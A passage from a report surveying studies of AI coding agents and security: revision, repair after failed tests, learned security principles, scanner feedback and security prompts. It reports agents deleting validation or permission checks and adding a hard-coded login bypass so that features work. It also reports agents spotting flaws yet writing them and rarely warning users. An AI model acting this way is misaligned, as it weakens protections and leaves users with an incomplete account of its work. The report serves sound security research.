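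The same reasoning applies to security. If code starts out secure, q = 1, so the first revision can only keep it secure or make it worse. Both GPT-4o experiments started from code that was meant to be secure and required a change in every round. This makes them a good test of whether repeated revision is safe, but a poor test of whether a model can repair an existing flaw.

Gao and colleagues made a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise its solutions to 30 puzzles three times, even when they were already right. With an up-to-date test report before each revision, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. By then, 84.7% had been correct at some point, so the model had broken some programs that worked. A user who doesn't understand code can avoid much of this damage by saving each version that works and returning to it when a later one fails.

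Outdated error messages can also lead a model to break working code. In another of their tests, a somewhat larger model received programs that were already correct. It broke 4 of 135 when the test report was current, and 34 of 135 when the report described an earlier, faulty version. A user who pastes in an error message from an earlier version of their code may cause the same problem.

A request such as "find and fix the security problems" implies that the code has some, and this kind of wording can push a model towards unnecessary changes. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models were more likely to find defects in correct code when the prompt told them to explain and fix it. It proposes prompts that don't require a fix and that have the model list what the code should do before judging it. *Are LLMs Reliable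 Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often rejected correct code, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

### Protecting the checks that already exist

Chen and colleagues argue that a written request for security is not enough when many rounds of competing requests follow. Their remedy is a harness with four AI agents. The first lists and locks the parts of the code that protect it, such as permission checks and input validation functions. The second writes the requested change. The third accepts the change only if it passes the tests, adds no serious findings from the scanner, stays within a size limit and leaves the locked parts intact. The fourth records why changes failed so the next attempt can avoid the same mistake. If attempts repeatedly fail, the harness keeps the previous version.

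One experiment compared the harness with simpler safeguards, using GPT-5-Nano to write the code. Because scanners miss so much, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code at the start and end of each chain for weakened protections. It found hidden degradation in 12.5% of chains without any safeguard, 20.8% when a scanner checked each change, and 2.1% with the full harness. But the harness completed only 77% of the requested changes.

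The scanner's apparent failure, a rise from 12.5% to 20.8%, could be due to chance, since there were at most 96 chains per method. The model also changed almost exactly as much code with the scanner as without it, which counts against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that passing the scan encouraged it to attempt larger changes. The individual examples are more convincing. When asked to simplify some code, a model deleted the function that validated users' input, and the scanner found nothing wrong. When asked for an administrator shortcut, the model added a route that bypassed the permission check.

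A harness like this requires very little from the user, who does not have to know which lines matter. It would probably stop an agent from removing an ownership check on the shop's order page. It would help much less if nobody ever wrote that check, because its list of protections comes mainly from the existing code and a general library of security rules.

### Models that reconsider their answers

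The newest commercial models are mostly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often revise their ideas on the way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this makes a difference to self-correction. The experiment placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and recorded how often the model still reached the right result. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

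1 − (success rate with the model's own mistake) / (success rate with the user's mistake)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when a mistake is in its own answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of mistakes in the user's message and 28% of those in its own answer would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap, so the models were often able to correct themselves but did not. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to training data, because the examples used to train reasoning models are full of corrections and ordinary training examples contain hardly any.

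The artificial mistakes were easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For those models, removing the blind spot would therefore not help with most real mistakes. The problems were mainly in mathematics, and none involved code.

Models seem to benefit from revising their answers mainly when they can check them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside information. One task was to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On difficult exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right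 to wrong, so its score barely changed.

These tasks did not include code either, but they suggest that the shop owner's rule, that customers must only see their own orders, should help more than a general request for security because it gives the model something definite to check.

Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review the security of their own code in 89 cases where the solver had proved it vulnerable. The models recognised that the code was vulnerable in 70 cases (79%), so asking for a review was useful even though they had written the flaws themselves. However, all 89 programs were flawed, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. The models were also older or smaller than the best ones available at the time, and the test did not ask them to repair anything.

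*SecReason* (2026) gives a reasoning model outside information while it is still thinking. Such models often draft code before they give their final answer, and a scanner checks each statement of the draft as soon as it is complete. On tasks where the unaided models tended to introduce vulnerabilities, fewer than 15% of runs produced code that was both secure and working. With the scanner's findings, between 73% and 98% did. The starting figure is not typical of the models' work because of how the tasks were selected, but the size of the increase suggests that these models could write secure code once the scanner had pointed out the flaw.

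## Showing an agent a failed security test, and how specific advice must be

A failed security test gives an agent more information than a scanner's warning, because it shows that an attack succeeded. For the leaking shop, such a test would log in as one customer, request another customer's order and check that the shop refuses. If the test failed, the agent would still have to find the cause.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents repair flaws when given this kind of evidence. It ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, on Qwen3.6, a fairly small open model. The results are only a rough guide to how Codex and Claude Code perform with the stronger models people normally use with them.

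### Repair after a failed test

The tasks were short Python problems from SeCodePLT, a benchmark in which each problem targets one type of weakness and comes with functional and security tests. The benchmark contains several variants of each problem, which the researchers call a family. They built sequences of tasks with four stages:

1. An agent wrote a program that worked but failed its security tests.
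2. The researchers showed the agent each failed case, with the input, the expected outcome and what the program did. They did not name the vulnerability or suggest a fix.
3. If the new version passed both kinds of tests, the agent went on to zero, three or six tasks that involved other weaknesses.
4. The agent then received two new tasks with the original type of weakness, one from the same family and one from a different family.

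Each sequence started with a task on which all three agents had written working but insecure code, so that every agent had something to repair. From the tasks that met this condition, the researchers picked those the agents failed most often, with at most two for each type of weakness. This produced 14 sequences covering 12 of the benchmark's 17 types. No available task met the condition for the other five types.

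Three agents each attempted a repair in all 14 sequences, and 36 of the 42 attempts (85.7%) succeeded. Codex repaired 11 of its 14 programs, Claude Code 12 and Qwen Code 13. These repairs count against the strong form of the claim, because the agents received only test results, which anyone could paste in without understanding them.

The conditions favoured the agent, however. Each program was a single function, so the agent hardly had to search for the fault, and a repair counted as successful if it passed the tests the agent had already seen. A program can pass those tests and still have the flaw. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, had one AI agent patch 101 known vulnerabilities in larger projects while another attacked the patched programs. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different way to exploit the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the original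 attack.

### The same flaw in the next session

A successful repair had almost no effect on the agents' later work. In a new session (a separate conversation), they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier task. Only an agent's instruction file and memory carry over between sessions, and although the agents had memory features, none of them saved anything about the repair.

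Guo and colleagues also tried keeping the repair in the conversation and asking the agent to add what it had learned to the file it reads at the start of every session. The ranges in the table cover the different numbers of tasks in between.

| What the agent had | Same flaw in a task from the same family | Same flaw in a task from another family |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier repair | 36.7% | 18.3% |
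| An earlier repair, then a new session | 30.6–35.8% | 17.8–21.7% |
| The repair still in the conversation | 13.9–17.1% | 20.0–25.1% |
| Its own note, then a new session | 13.9–15.6% | 13.9–16.7% |

Both methods more than halved the rate on variants of the repaired problem, even after six other tasks. Neither clearly helped with different problems with the same weakness. The agents wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, and 13 of those notes tied the lesson to functions or data fields from the repaired task. Asking for a note takes one sentence and no security knowledge, but it mostly protects against repeating the mistake in similar code.

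The percentages count programs that worked but were insecure. The remaining runs include programs that did not work, so a rate of 27.5% does not mean that the other 72.5% were secure.

Agents can also identify a weakness and write it anyway. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents identified the relevant defect in at least 64.2% of cases and still implemented the insecure pattern. When asked about this separately, they cited the style of the existing code as a main reason.

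### Six levels of advice

Security advice could help the agents even though experience from an earlier repair had not. Guo and colleagues gave them the later tasks again, without the earlier repair, and added security advice to the prompt at six levels of detail. Some of the advice came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

The examples in the table are for a task in which a program stores users' data in a shared cache, which keeps data ready for quick use. The weakness, CWE-770, is that the program doesn't limit how much it stores, so an attacker can exhaust its memory. The percentages are averages over all the later tasks.

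| Advice | Example for the cache task | What its writer must know | Same flaw written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 27.5% |
| General reminder | Follow good security practice | Only that security matters | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP principles | The whole list, including one on checking the length of data | Where to find the list | 24.2% |
| Relevant OWASP principles | Three principles about the range and length of data | Which weakness the task invites | 23.3% |
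| Principle restated for that class of code | In any shared, long-lived store, limit the number and size of entries, and accept data within the limits as before | How the weakness arises in such code, and what must keep working | 16.7% |
| Advice for the task | Store the data only if the cache and the new entry are both below a maximum size; otherwise return False | Which check this program needs | 6.9% |
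| Description of the reference fix | The same, with limits of 10,000 entries in the cache and 1,000 items in the new data | The finished repair | 8.1% |

The improvements from the reminder and from both sets of OWASP principles were small enough to be due to chance. The first clear improvement came when the researchers restated the principle for a class of code. Adding details of the reference fix to the advice for the task didn't improve results further.

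When the researchers selected the relevant principles by hand, the result was barely better than with all 218, so finding the right principle was not the main difficulty. The researchers judged that a published principle directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 later tasks. The agents had this advice, but reading "validate data length" did not lead them to put a limit on a cache.

Better-informed advice prevented more flaws, which supports the weak form of the claim. But the amount of engineering knowledge needed to give such advice depends on the flaw. A shop owner is unlikely to think of limiting a cache, but the owner's rule about who may see which orders is already close to advice for a class of code.

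A failed test can partly replace advice for a single task, because it is just as specific to one program. But it can't prevent a flaw the way advice can, because the program has to be written before it can be tested.

### Advice that agents learn from their failures

Guo and colleagues then automated the writing of principles for classes of code. Their system, also called PRECEPT, starts with a library of published principles and repeatedly revises it:

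1. The coding agent attempts 507 training tasks with the current library.
2. Other instances of the same model examine the failures and look for one of four causes. The library may have no suitable principle, the agent may not have opened the right document, the principle may ask for too weak a check, or it may be so strict that the program rejects valid input.
3. These instances draft a revision. It describes the situation in which the principle applies, the check the code needs and the behaviour it must still allow. The system sends back drafts that reuse names or details from a training task.
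4. The agent runs again with the old and new libraries. The system keeps the revision only if the results improve and the share of working programs does not fall clearly more than three points below that of an agent with no library.

One principle concerned redirects, which send a visitor from one web address to another. When given the published version, the agent wrote code that redirected visitors to any address. It added a check when given a revised version, but the check accepted "//evil.com", which a browser treats as the address of another site. The system attributed this failure to the principle's check and revised the principle again.

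The researchers tested the final libraries on 129 tasks from families that had played no part in the training.

| Agent | Programs that worked | Programs that worked and were secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3% → 51.4% | 41.7% → 50.6% | 81.3% → 98.5% |
| Claude Code | 46.3% → 49.8% | 36.9% → 48.5% | 79.7% → 97.1% |
| Qwen Code | 45.0% → 48.9% | 36.9% → 47.8% | 81.9% → 97.8% |

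The middle column rose by 9 to 12 percentage points. It is a better measure of what a user would gain than the last column, impressive as that is, because about half of the programs did not work, with or without the library.

On the 14 sequences, agents that received the library for the later tasks wrote the same type of flaw in 11.5% of runs, compared with 16.7% with principles that the researchers had restated by hand. When agents had the library from the beginning, they often avoided the first flaw. In the 17 cases where they still wrote it and repaired it, recurrence fell less, from 32.0% to 24.5%.

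The benefit varied with the type of weakness. On the test tasks about unlimited storage, Codex never wrote secure code without the library, but 68% of its programs worked and were secure with it. On the ten tasks about incorrect authorization, the category closest to the shop's fault, Codex produced no working programs under any condition, so those results don't show whether the library helps with that weakness.

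One learned principle also reduced the number of programs that worked. It recommended a Python function for filling in templates, which suited the tasks it came from but led Codex to print "Hello, {Alice}!" with stray brackets on other tasks. The programs that did work were still secure.

No security expert took part in the revisions, and the model that drafted them was no stronger than the one writing the code. The process still relied on human expertise, because people had prepared the published principles, the security tests and the reference fixes. Each library took at least 35,600 runs of the coding agent to produce, so building one is a job for a toolmaker rather than a shop owner. However, a library learned with one agent worked about as well in the other two. In large existing projects, none of the libraries made a significant difference.

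### Warnings that a model writes for itself

It takes much less work to ask the model, before it starts, what might go wrong. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had eight models list five weaknesses that might arise in a task, then write the program while avoiding them. All eight models are now old, and the strongest was GPT-4o.

The researchers used three sets of Python tasks, with each task designed around a particular weakness. The first was a version of SeCodePLT. The second, SecurityEval, has fewer tasks but many more types of weakness, and the third, CyberSecEval, draws on insecure code from real open-source projects. The static analysis tool CodeQL checked whether each program contained the weakness its task was designed around. The table shows the share of programs that did, without and with the model's own warnings.

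| Model | SeCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% → 2.6% | 25.6% → 13.2% | 17.1% → 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.7% → 2.4% | 12.4% → 22.3% | 19.0% → 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 6.6% | 24.0% → 15.7% | 17.1% → 16.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 4.0% → 3.6% | 24.0% → 24.0% | 22.7% → 24.0% |
| Average of all eight models | 8.5% → 5.7% | 20.7% → 19.5% | 17.6% → 15.9% |

GPT-4o improved a lot and most of the other models only a little, partly because GPT-4o was better at predicting the weakness. Its five warnings included the right weakness on 765 of 1,071 SeCodePLT tasks, and on those tasks the rate fell from 14.0% to 0.4%. CodeLlama 7B predicted the right weakness on only 270 tasks.

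The researchers also tried telling the models the correct weakness. For GPT-4o on SeCodePLT, giving only the weakness's name lowered the rate to 1.2%, and explaining how it could arise in the task lowered it to 1.1%. GPT-4o's own warnings had already lowered the rate to 2.6%, so a user who knew the correct weakness could have added little on these tasks.

This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that relevant principles hardly helped. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues chose tasks on which their agents kept failing. Another is that they ran attacks against the programs, while Yan and colleagues relied on CodeQL and did not test whether the programs worked, so a broken program could count as a success. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that judging security with a static analysis tool alone overestimates it by 7 to 21 times,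 and that 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure programs do not work.

### Raw and explained scanner reports

Yan and colleagues also gave the models CodeQL's reports on code that the models had written without any warnings. A raw report contained the type of weakness, a one-sentence description and the position in the code. In another condition, GPT-4o rewrote the report to explain the danger and suggest a remedy. GPT-4o's role was similar to that of the programmers in Olausson and colleagues' experiment, whose explanations had helped GPT-4 repair ordinary bugs.

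The table shows how far each kind of report reduced the share of programs with the weakness in question, in percentage points.

| Model | SeCodePLT: raw | SeCodePLT: explained | SecurityEval: raw | SecurityEval: explained | CyberSecEval: raw | CyberSecEval: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
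| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Average | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

These figures are changes in the share of all programs that had the weakness, and most programs did not have it to begin with. On SeCodePLT, for example, GPT-4o's rate fell 7.3 points, from 15.0% to 7.7%, so about half of the flaws remained even after an explanation.

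One example shows how an explanation can help. A program unpacked an archive into a folder without checking the names of the files inside. An attacker could use a name containing "../" to write a file outside the folder, elsewhere on the computer. When given the raw report, the model cleaned up the names but still let through some that began with "../". When given the explanation, it checked that each file would end up inside the folder and stopped if any file would not.

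On CyberSecEval, however, explanations did slightly worse than raw reports on average. The difference was largest for StarCoder2, whose rate fell from 22.7% to 11.8% with the raw report but only to 18.7% with the explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo still benefited from explanations. The researchers suggest that weaker models struggled because each program had more weaknesses, which made the explanations longer and required several changes at once. They had not checked the quality of the explanations for this benchmark, so it may also have been lower.

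The models also explained the reports to themselves. GPT-4o did about as well this way as when it acted as the outside expert, as expected, since it wrote the explanations in both cases. Llama 3.1 8B did badly, and its vulnerability rate on SecurityEval rose from 24.0% before the repair to 27.1% afterwards. A user with a capable model can probably paste in a scanner report without adding a diagnosis, but these results don't show how often the repaired program would still work.

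### When the scanner is wrong

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested scanner feedback more strictly. They gave three models the scanners' alerts in several ways, then checked whether each program worked and whether it was secure. To judge security separately from the scanners, they used security tests on one benchmark, live attacks on another and an AI judge on a third.

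On the benchmark with security tests, two common scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so an agent that repaired only what the scanners found would have left nearly all of these programs unrepaired.

The AI judge assessed programs written for a benchmark whose tasks were chosen because scanners flag their solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash raised its share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4% when it received scanner alerts while writing. It reached 63.5% by criticising and revising its own code without a scanner, which suggests that much of the gain did not depend on the alerts. The other two models, both older, did not benefit significantly.

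A program with fewer alerts was often no safer. On the same benchmark, scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the AI judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

The models also acted on alerts that they should have ignored. Some tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its machine, which one scanner flags as a risk. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting despite instructions in the prompt to put the task first, which made the application unreachable. A user who doesn't understand the alert can still catch this problem by checking that the program works after the repair.

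### Who produces the failed test

A person or tool must first produce the failed test, which can be difficult even for a publicly known vulnerability. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes an attempt to collect working tests for 1,000 recorded vulnerabilities. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable version of the program and pass on the repaired one. The researchers spent up to two hours on each vulnerability and obtained working tests for 230, mostly by adapting public tests. They wrote tests for only 38 of the 558 vulnerabilities that had no public test.

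AI can take over some of this work. In *AuraForge* (2026), one agent researches a vulnerability in public records and another writes the tests, which must also fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. This method only works for flaws that someone has already found and fixed, so it can't be used for the leak in one particular shop, which no public record describes.

An agent can also write a test from its own reading of the code. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreRepair*, tried this on 169 of the *PATCHEVAL* vulnerabilities that have working tests. They told the agents where the vulnerable code was but withheld the tests and the type of weakness. Codex repaired 34.3% of them with the model GPT-5.6-Luna and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

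The researchers then asked a different agent to write a test that demonstrated the flaw, patch the code and run the test again. With the same two models, it repaired 33.7% and 58.0% of the vulnerabilities. Without this instruction, the agent had repaired 32.5% and 57.4%, so writing its own tests helped it repair only one or two more of the 169 vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the agent often misjudging the flaw, because a test based on a wrong diagnosis can pass while the real flaw remains.

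Combining approaches helped more. The full system had three agents study the structure of the code, the developers' intentions and a self-written test, then merged their findings and patches. It repaired 39.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna and 71.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still without outside test results.

Agents do worse when they also have to find the flaw. *SecProbe* (2026) tested combinations of model and harness on 353 tasks that required both finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The best combination, which used GLM-5.3, fully succeeded in 28.3% of runs, followed by one using GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.1%. Many of the other runs made partial progress. These tasks involved whole code repositories, so the gap between 28.3% and the 85.7% in Guo and colleagues' experiment reflects harder programs as well as the missing test results.

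## Security prompts that a non-expert can write

A user who cannot diagnose what is wrong with an app can still ask an agent to make it "ready for production", or paste in a paragraph of security rules that somebody else wrote. Deng and colleagues tested short requests of the first kind on flaws from real apps. Andročec (2026, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*) tested a paragraph of rules on 400 newly built apps.

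Both experiments are about preventing flaws rather than repairing them, so they test the claim only indirectly. They measure how much security a user can get from an agent without knowing what might go wrong.

### Why 200 live apps had flaws

Deng and colleagues took the flaws they used from their audit of 200 deployed apps, 91% of which had at least one vulnerability. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They kept projects that an AI had started and in which AI had written more than 85% of both the code and the saved changes. They then picked 200 at random from the web apps that anyone could reach online.

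These criteria say nothing about the owners' skill. Some owners may be programmers who chose to leave the coding to AI.

The audit had four steps:

1. Two coding agents examined every app, each with two different sets of auditing instructions, which gave four reports per app.
2. A model merged duplicate findings and discarded those that posed no real danger.
3. Another agent checked whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site.
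4. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each remaining candidate. It counted only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

This produced 1,186 vulnerabilities, or about six per app. The paper's first version, from June 2026, reported 1,471. The difference suggests the criteria leave some room for judgement. In the first version, the two reviewers accepted 97% of the candidates that reached them, so the AI had already done most of the filtering.

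The audit also had no comparison group of apps written by people. The researchers found much higher rates in the AI-built apps than OWASP reports for ordinary software, which did not go through the same audit.

The researchers read the code, its comments and its change history to work out why each flaw arose. Three of the causes they identified, which together account for 70% of the flaws, are especially relevant to someone who can't read code.

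| Cause | Share of flaws | Example | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app needed a security rule that nobody had stated | 55.5% | A page displays data from another service without first making it harmless, so the data can contain code that runs in a visitor's browser | A normal page |
| A bug fix weakened a protection | 8.4% | An agent gets uploads working by removing the check that the visitor has logged in | Uploads that work |
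| The agent silently left a step to the user | 6.1% | An app writes its users' password records to a backup file, and the owner has to keep that file out of the public copy of the code | A successful backup |

The leaking order page would belong in the table's first row, although its owner could easily have stated the missing rule. Stating the rule in the table's first example, about making outside data harmless, does take security knowledge.

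Bug fixes are especially risky for people who mostly type "it's broken". In one of the audited apps, the login had stopped working because of an error with Supabase, the service meant to check passwords. The fix added a second way to log in, which reported a successful login if the visitor typed the one email address and password written directly into the code. According to a comment in the code, it was added because Supabase's login was broken.

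An owner who had asked for a working login would have got one, but anyone who read the code, which was public, could also have got in. Trying a wrong password would not have exposed this flaw, because the new login rejected wrong passwords. That test would have been enough in another audited app, where the login page let in anybody, whatever they typed.

### Building the same features again

To see what might have prevented 70 of the flaws, Deng and colleagues restored each app's code to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature. Then they checked whether the same flaw, or a similar one, had come back.

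In the baseline, the agent was Claude Code with its default settings and a mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt was short and written as a non-expert would write it. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. The researchers ran every flaw three times in every configuration, which made

70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs

or 210 per configuration. The paper's first version had replayed only 15 flaws, with 45 runs per configuration. The table gives the share of runs in which the flaw returned.

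| Configuration | First version, 15 flaws | Revised version, 70 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt (baseline) | 40% | 25.7% |
| Short prompt plus "ready for production" | 13% | 11.0% |
| Short prompt, security-hardened harness | 22% | 11.9% |
| Short prompt plus "review your changes" | 18% | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 56% | 45.7% |
| Short prompt, weaker model | 40% | 39.5% |
| Short prompt, stronger model | 33% | 26.2% |

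The eighth configuration added a request for well-structured code. The flaw returned in 434 runs across all configurations, which leaves 48 for this one, or 22.9% of its runs, close to the baseline.

The phrase "ready for production" cut the number of runs with the flaw from 54 to 23, even though it doesn't mention security. It may work by indicating to the agent that the app is not a demonstration. Many of the audited flaws were temporary shortcuts that nobody had replaced, such as a login page with a note to add the password check later.

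The hardened harness did about as well. It gave the agent *security-and-hardening*, a ready-made set of instructions from agent-skills that covers common web weaknesses, logins, secret keys and checks on third-party code packages. A single command installs it. The user has to know that such instruction sets exist, but not which instructions a particular app needs.

"Review your changes" made almost no difference in the larger experiment, where the flaw returned in 50 runs instead of 54. In the first version it had looked like one of the two best options, and the researchers recommended it, but fifteen flaws from three apps were evidently too few to judge it by. The first version also found that the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, made far fewer of the mistakes that came from missing security knowledge (13% of runs, compared with 60%) but more of those that came from shortcuts and quick fixes.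 This finding calls for the same caution, because each figure comes from only 15 runs in a single app.

In the larger experiment, the strongest model was no better overall than the mid-range one, with 55 runs against 54. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was clearly worse. All three are several generations old, so these results don't show how today's best models would do.

### Why technical detail made things worse

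The detailed technical prompt did worst. The flaw returned in 96 of 210 runs, almost twice as many as with the short prompt. Both prompts asked for the same feature, but the detailed one also described how to build it.

The researchers attribute this to the agent following detailed instructions more literally and relying less on its own judgement about security. When a prompt described every part of a login page but left out a protection, the agent tended to leave it out too. They based this explanation on watching the agent work and did not test it separately. It is plausible because a short prompt leaves more decisions to the agent, which has some knowledge of security.

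This result suggests that a user doesn't have to write like an engineer, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless. The detailed prompt explained how to build a feature but didn't warn about how an attacker might abuse it. A programmer who gave only building instructions could get a less secure result than a beginner who asked for the same thing in one sentence, though a programmer who also specified the protections might have done better than every row in the table.

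A non-expert can easily sound like an expert by having a chatbot expand a short request into a technical specification and then giving that to a coding agent. This may also be risky, but the experiment did not test it.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports a similar effect with newer models. The researchers asked agents to fill in a missing part of a C or C++ program and varied whether similar code elsewhere in the program was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. Telling the agents to follow the structure and style of the existing code widened the gap for every model tested, from 49 to 55 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

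An unrepaired flaw can therefore spread as an owner's app grows. One sentence of general advice helped: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." With this sentence added to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in all of its attempts when the nearby code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when the nearby code already contained a similar flaw.

### Recognising a risk and leaving it in

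An agent may identify a risk and still not deal with it. Deng and colleagues found that the agent had identified the danger in 90 (21%) of the 434 runs in which a flaw had returned. It often left a warning or a recommendation in a code comment. A programmer might read the comment and act on it, but an owner who never opens the code won't know it is there.

An app may also already contain the code needed to avoid a flaw. One of the replayed flaws was in an app that connects to Shopify shops. The app stored its access token, a secret that lets it act on a shop's behalf, as plain text, even though its code contained an unused function for encrypting such secrets. In the paper's first version, this flaw returned in 17 of 24 runs, including all three with the stronger model, but it never returned with the "ready for production" prompt.

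*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* measured the gap more directly. When an agent had written vulnerable code, the researchers asked it a question in the same conversation that anyone could ask: "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" They counted an answer only if it identified the specific flaw. They also checked whether the agent had warned about the flaw without being asked, in its final message before the review question.

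| Model | Warned the user unasked | Identified the flaw when asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 75.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 64.2% |

Users would usually have learned about the flaw if they had asked, but would hardly ever have been warned otherwise.

A user can ask the follow-up question without diagnosing anything, but the researchers didn't ask the agents to repair the flaws they found. They also asked the question only about vulnerable code, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about secure code.

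These answers seem to conflict with the poor result for "review your changes". Timing may be one reason. In the replay experiment, the request was part of the original prompt, so the review was one more item in a longer job. The other researchers asked a separate question after the work was done. The kinds of flaw also differed. In the C and C++ programs, the flaw was in a short passage that the agent had just written, whereas a flaw in a web app can depend on several files. No experiment here compares the two ways of asking on the same tasks.

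### How much a model knows, and how much it uses

*SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on secure code generation, compared models' knowledge of security with the code they write. The researchers turned published rules for secure programming into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. Four models' average scores ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the model and the set of rules.

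The researchers then had the same models write programs, and ran functional tests and attacks against those programs. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the strongest of the four models and now an old one. "Small tasks" are single functions, and "web apps" are complete server programs.

| How the model worked | Small tasks: worked | Small tasks: worked and were secure | Web apps: worked | Web apps: worked and were secure |
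|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| Prompt with a security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| Criticising and revising its own code | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| Inside the Codex harness | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

The size of the gap between the quiz scores and these percentages doesn't mean much, because choosing the right answer to a question is easier than building a working app. But the quiz scores do rule out the idea that the models wrote insecure programs because they had never learned the rules.

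The security reminder helped on small tasks without breaking many programs. With self-criticism, 95.8% of the programs that still worked on small tasks were secure, but so many others broke that the user would have ended up with fewer working, secure programs than before. In one case, the model replaced the encryption that the task required with a more modern type, a sensible change in itself, but the rest of the system could no longer decrypt the data.

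The biggest gain came from the harness, which let the model work with files and run commands. The harness added no new security advice and did not show the model the results of the attacks. Patir and colleagues conclude that part of the difficulty is ordinary software construction, such as putting a protection in the right place without breaking the surrounding code. Most people who build apps with AI already use this kind of harness, so they get this benefit without asking for it.

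### One paragraph added to 100 specifications

Andročec tested a longer request that a user could copy without understanding it. The experiment began with 100 written specifications for web apps, which ranged from tiny tools to platforms with several kinds of user. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, built each app twice. One prompt contained only the specification and a request for a runnable app. The other was identical except for one extra paragraph of security requirements. This made

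100 specifications × 2 agents × 2 prompts = 400 apps

The paragraph was the same every time. It told the agent to follow OWASP's advice throughout and listed specific protections, including storing passwords in scrambled form, checking everything users type, keeping secret keys out of the code, and letting users act only on their own data. The last is a general version of the rule that the leaking shop lacked.

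Every app had a twin built from the same specification by the same agent, so differences in difficulty between specifications largely cancel out and are unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Each agent built each version only once, however, so chance variation between runs could still affect the results.

Andročec ran the same set of scanners on all 400 apps and compared the number of findings with a rate ratio:

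rate ratio = findings per app with the paragraph / findings per app without it

Claude Code's apps averaged 20.15 findings without the paragraph and 13.18 with it, a ratio of 0.65. For Codex, the averages were 20.04 and 13.84, a ratio of 0.69. A statistical model that also accounted for each app's complexity and programming language gave a ratio of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), a reduction of about a third.

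The effect was similar for both agents, so it probably isn't specific to one product. It seemed somewhat smaller for complicated apps (26% to 30% fewer findings) than for simple ones (37% to 41% fewer), though the evidence for that difference is weak.

### Twice as many packages

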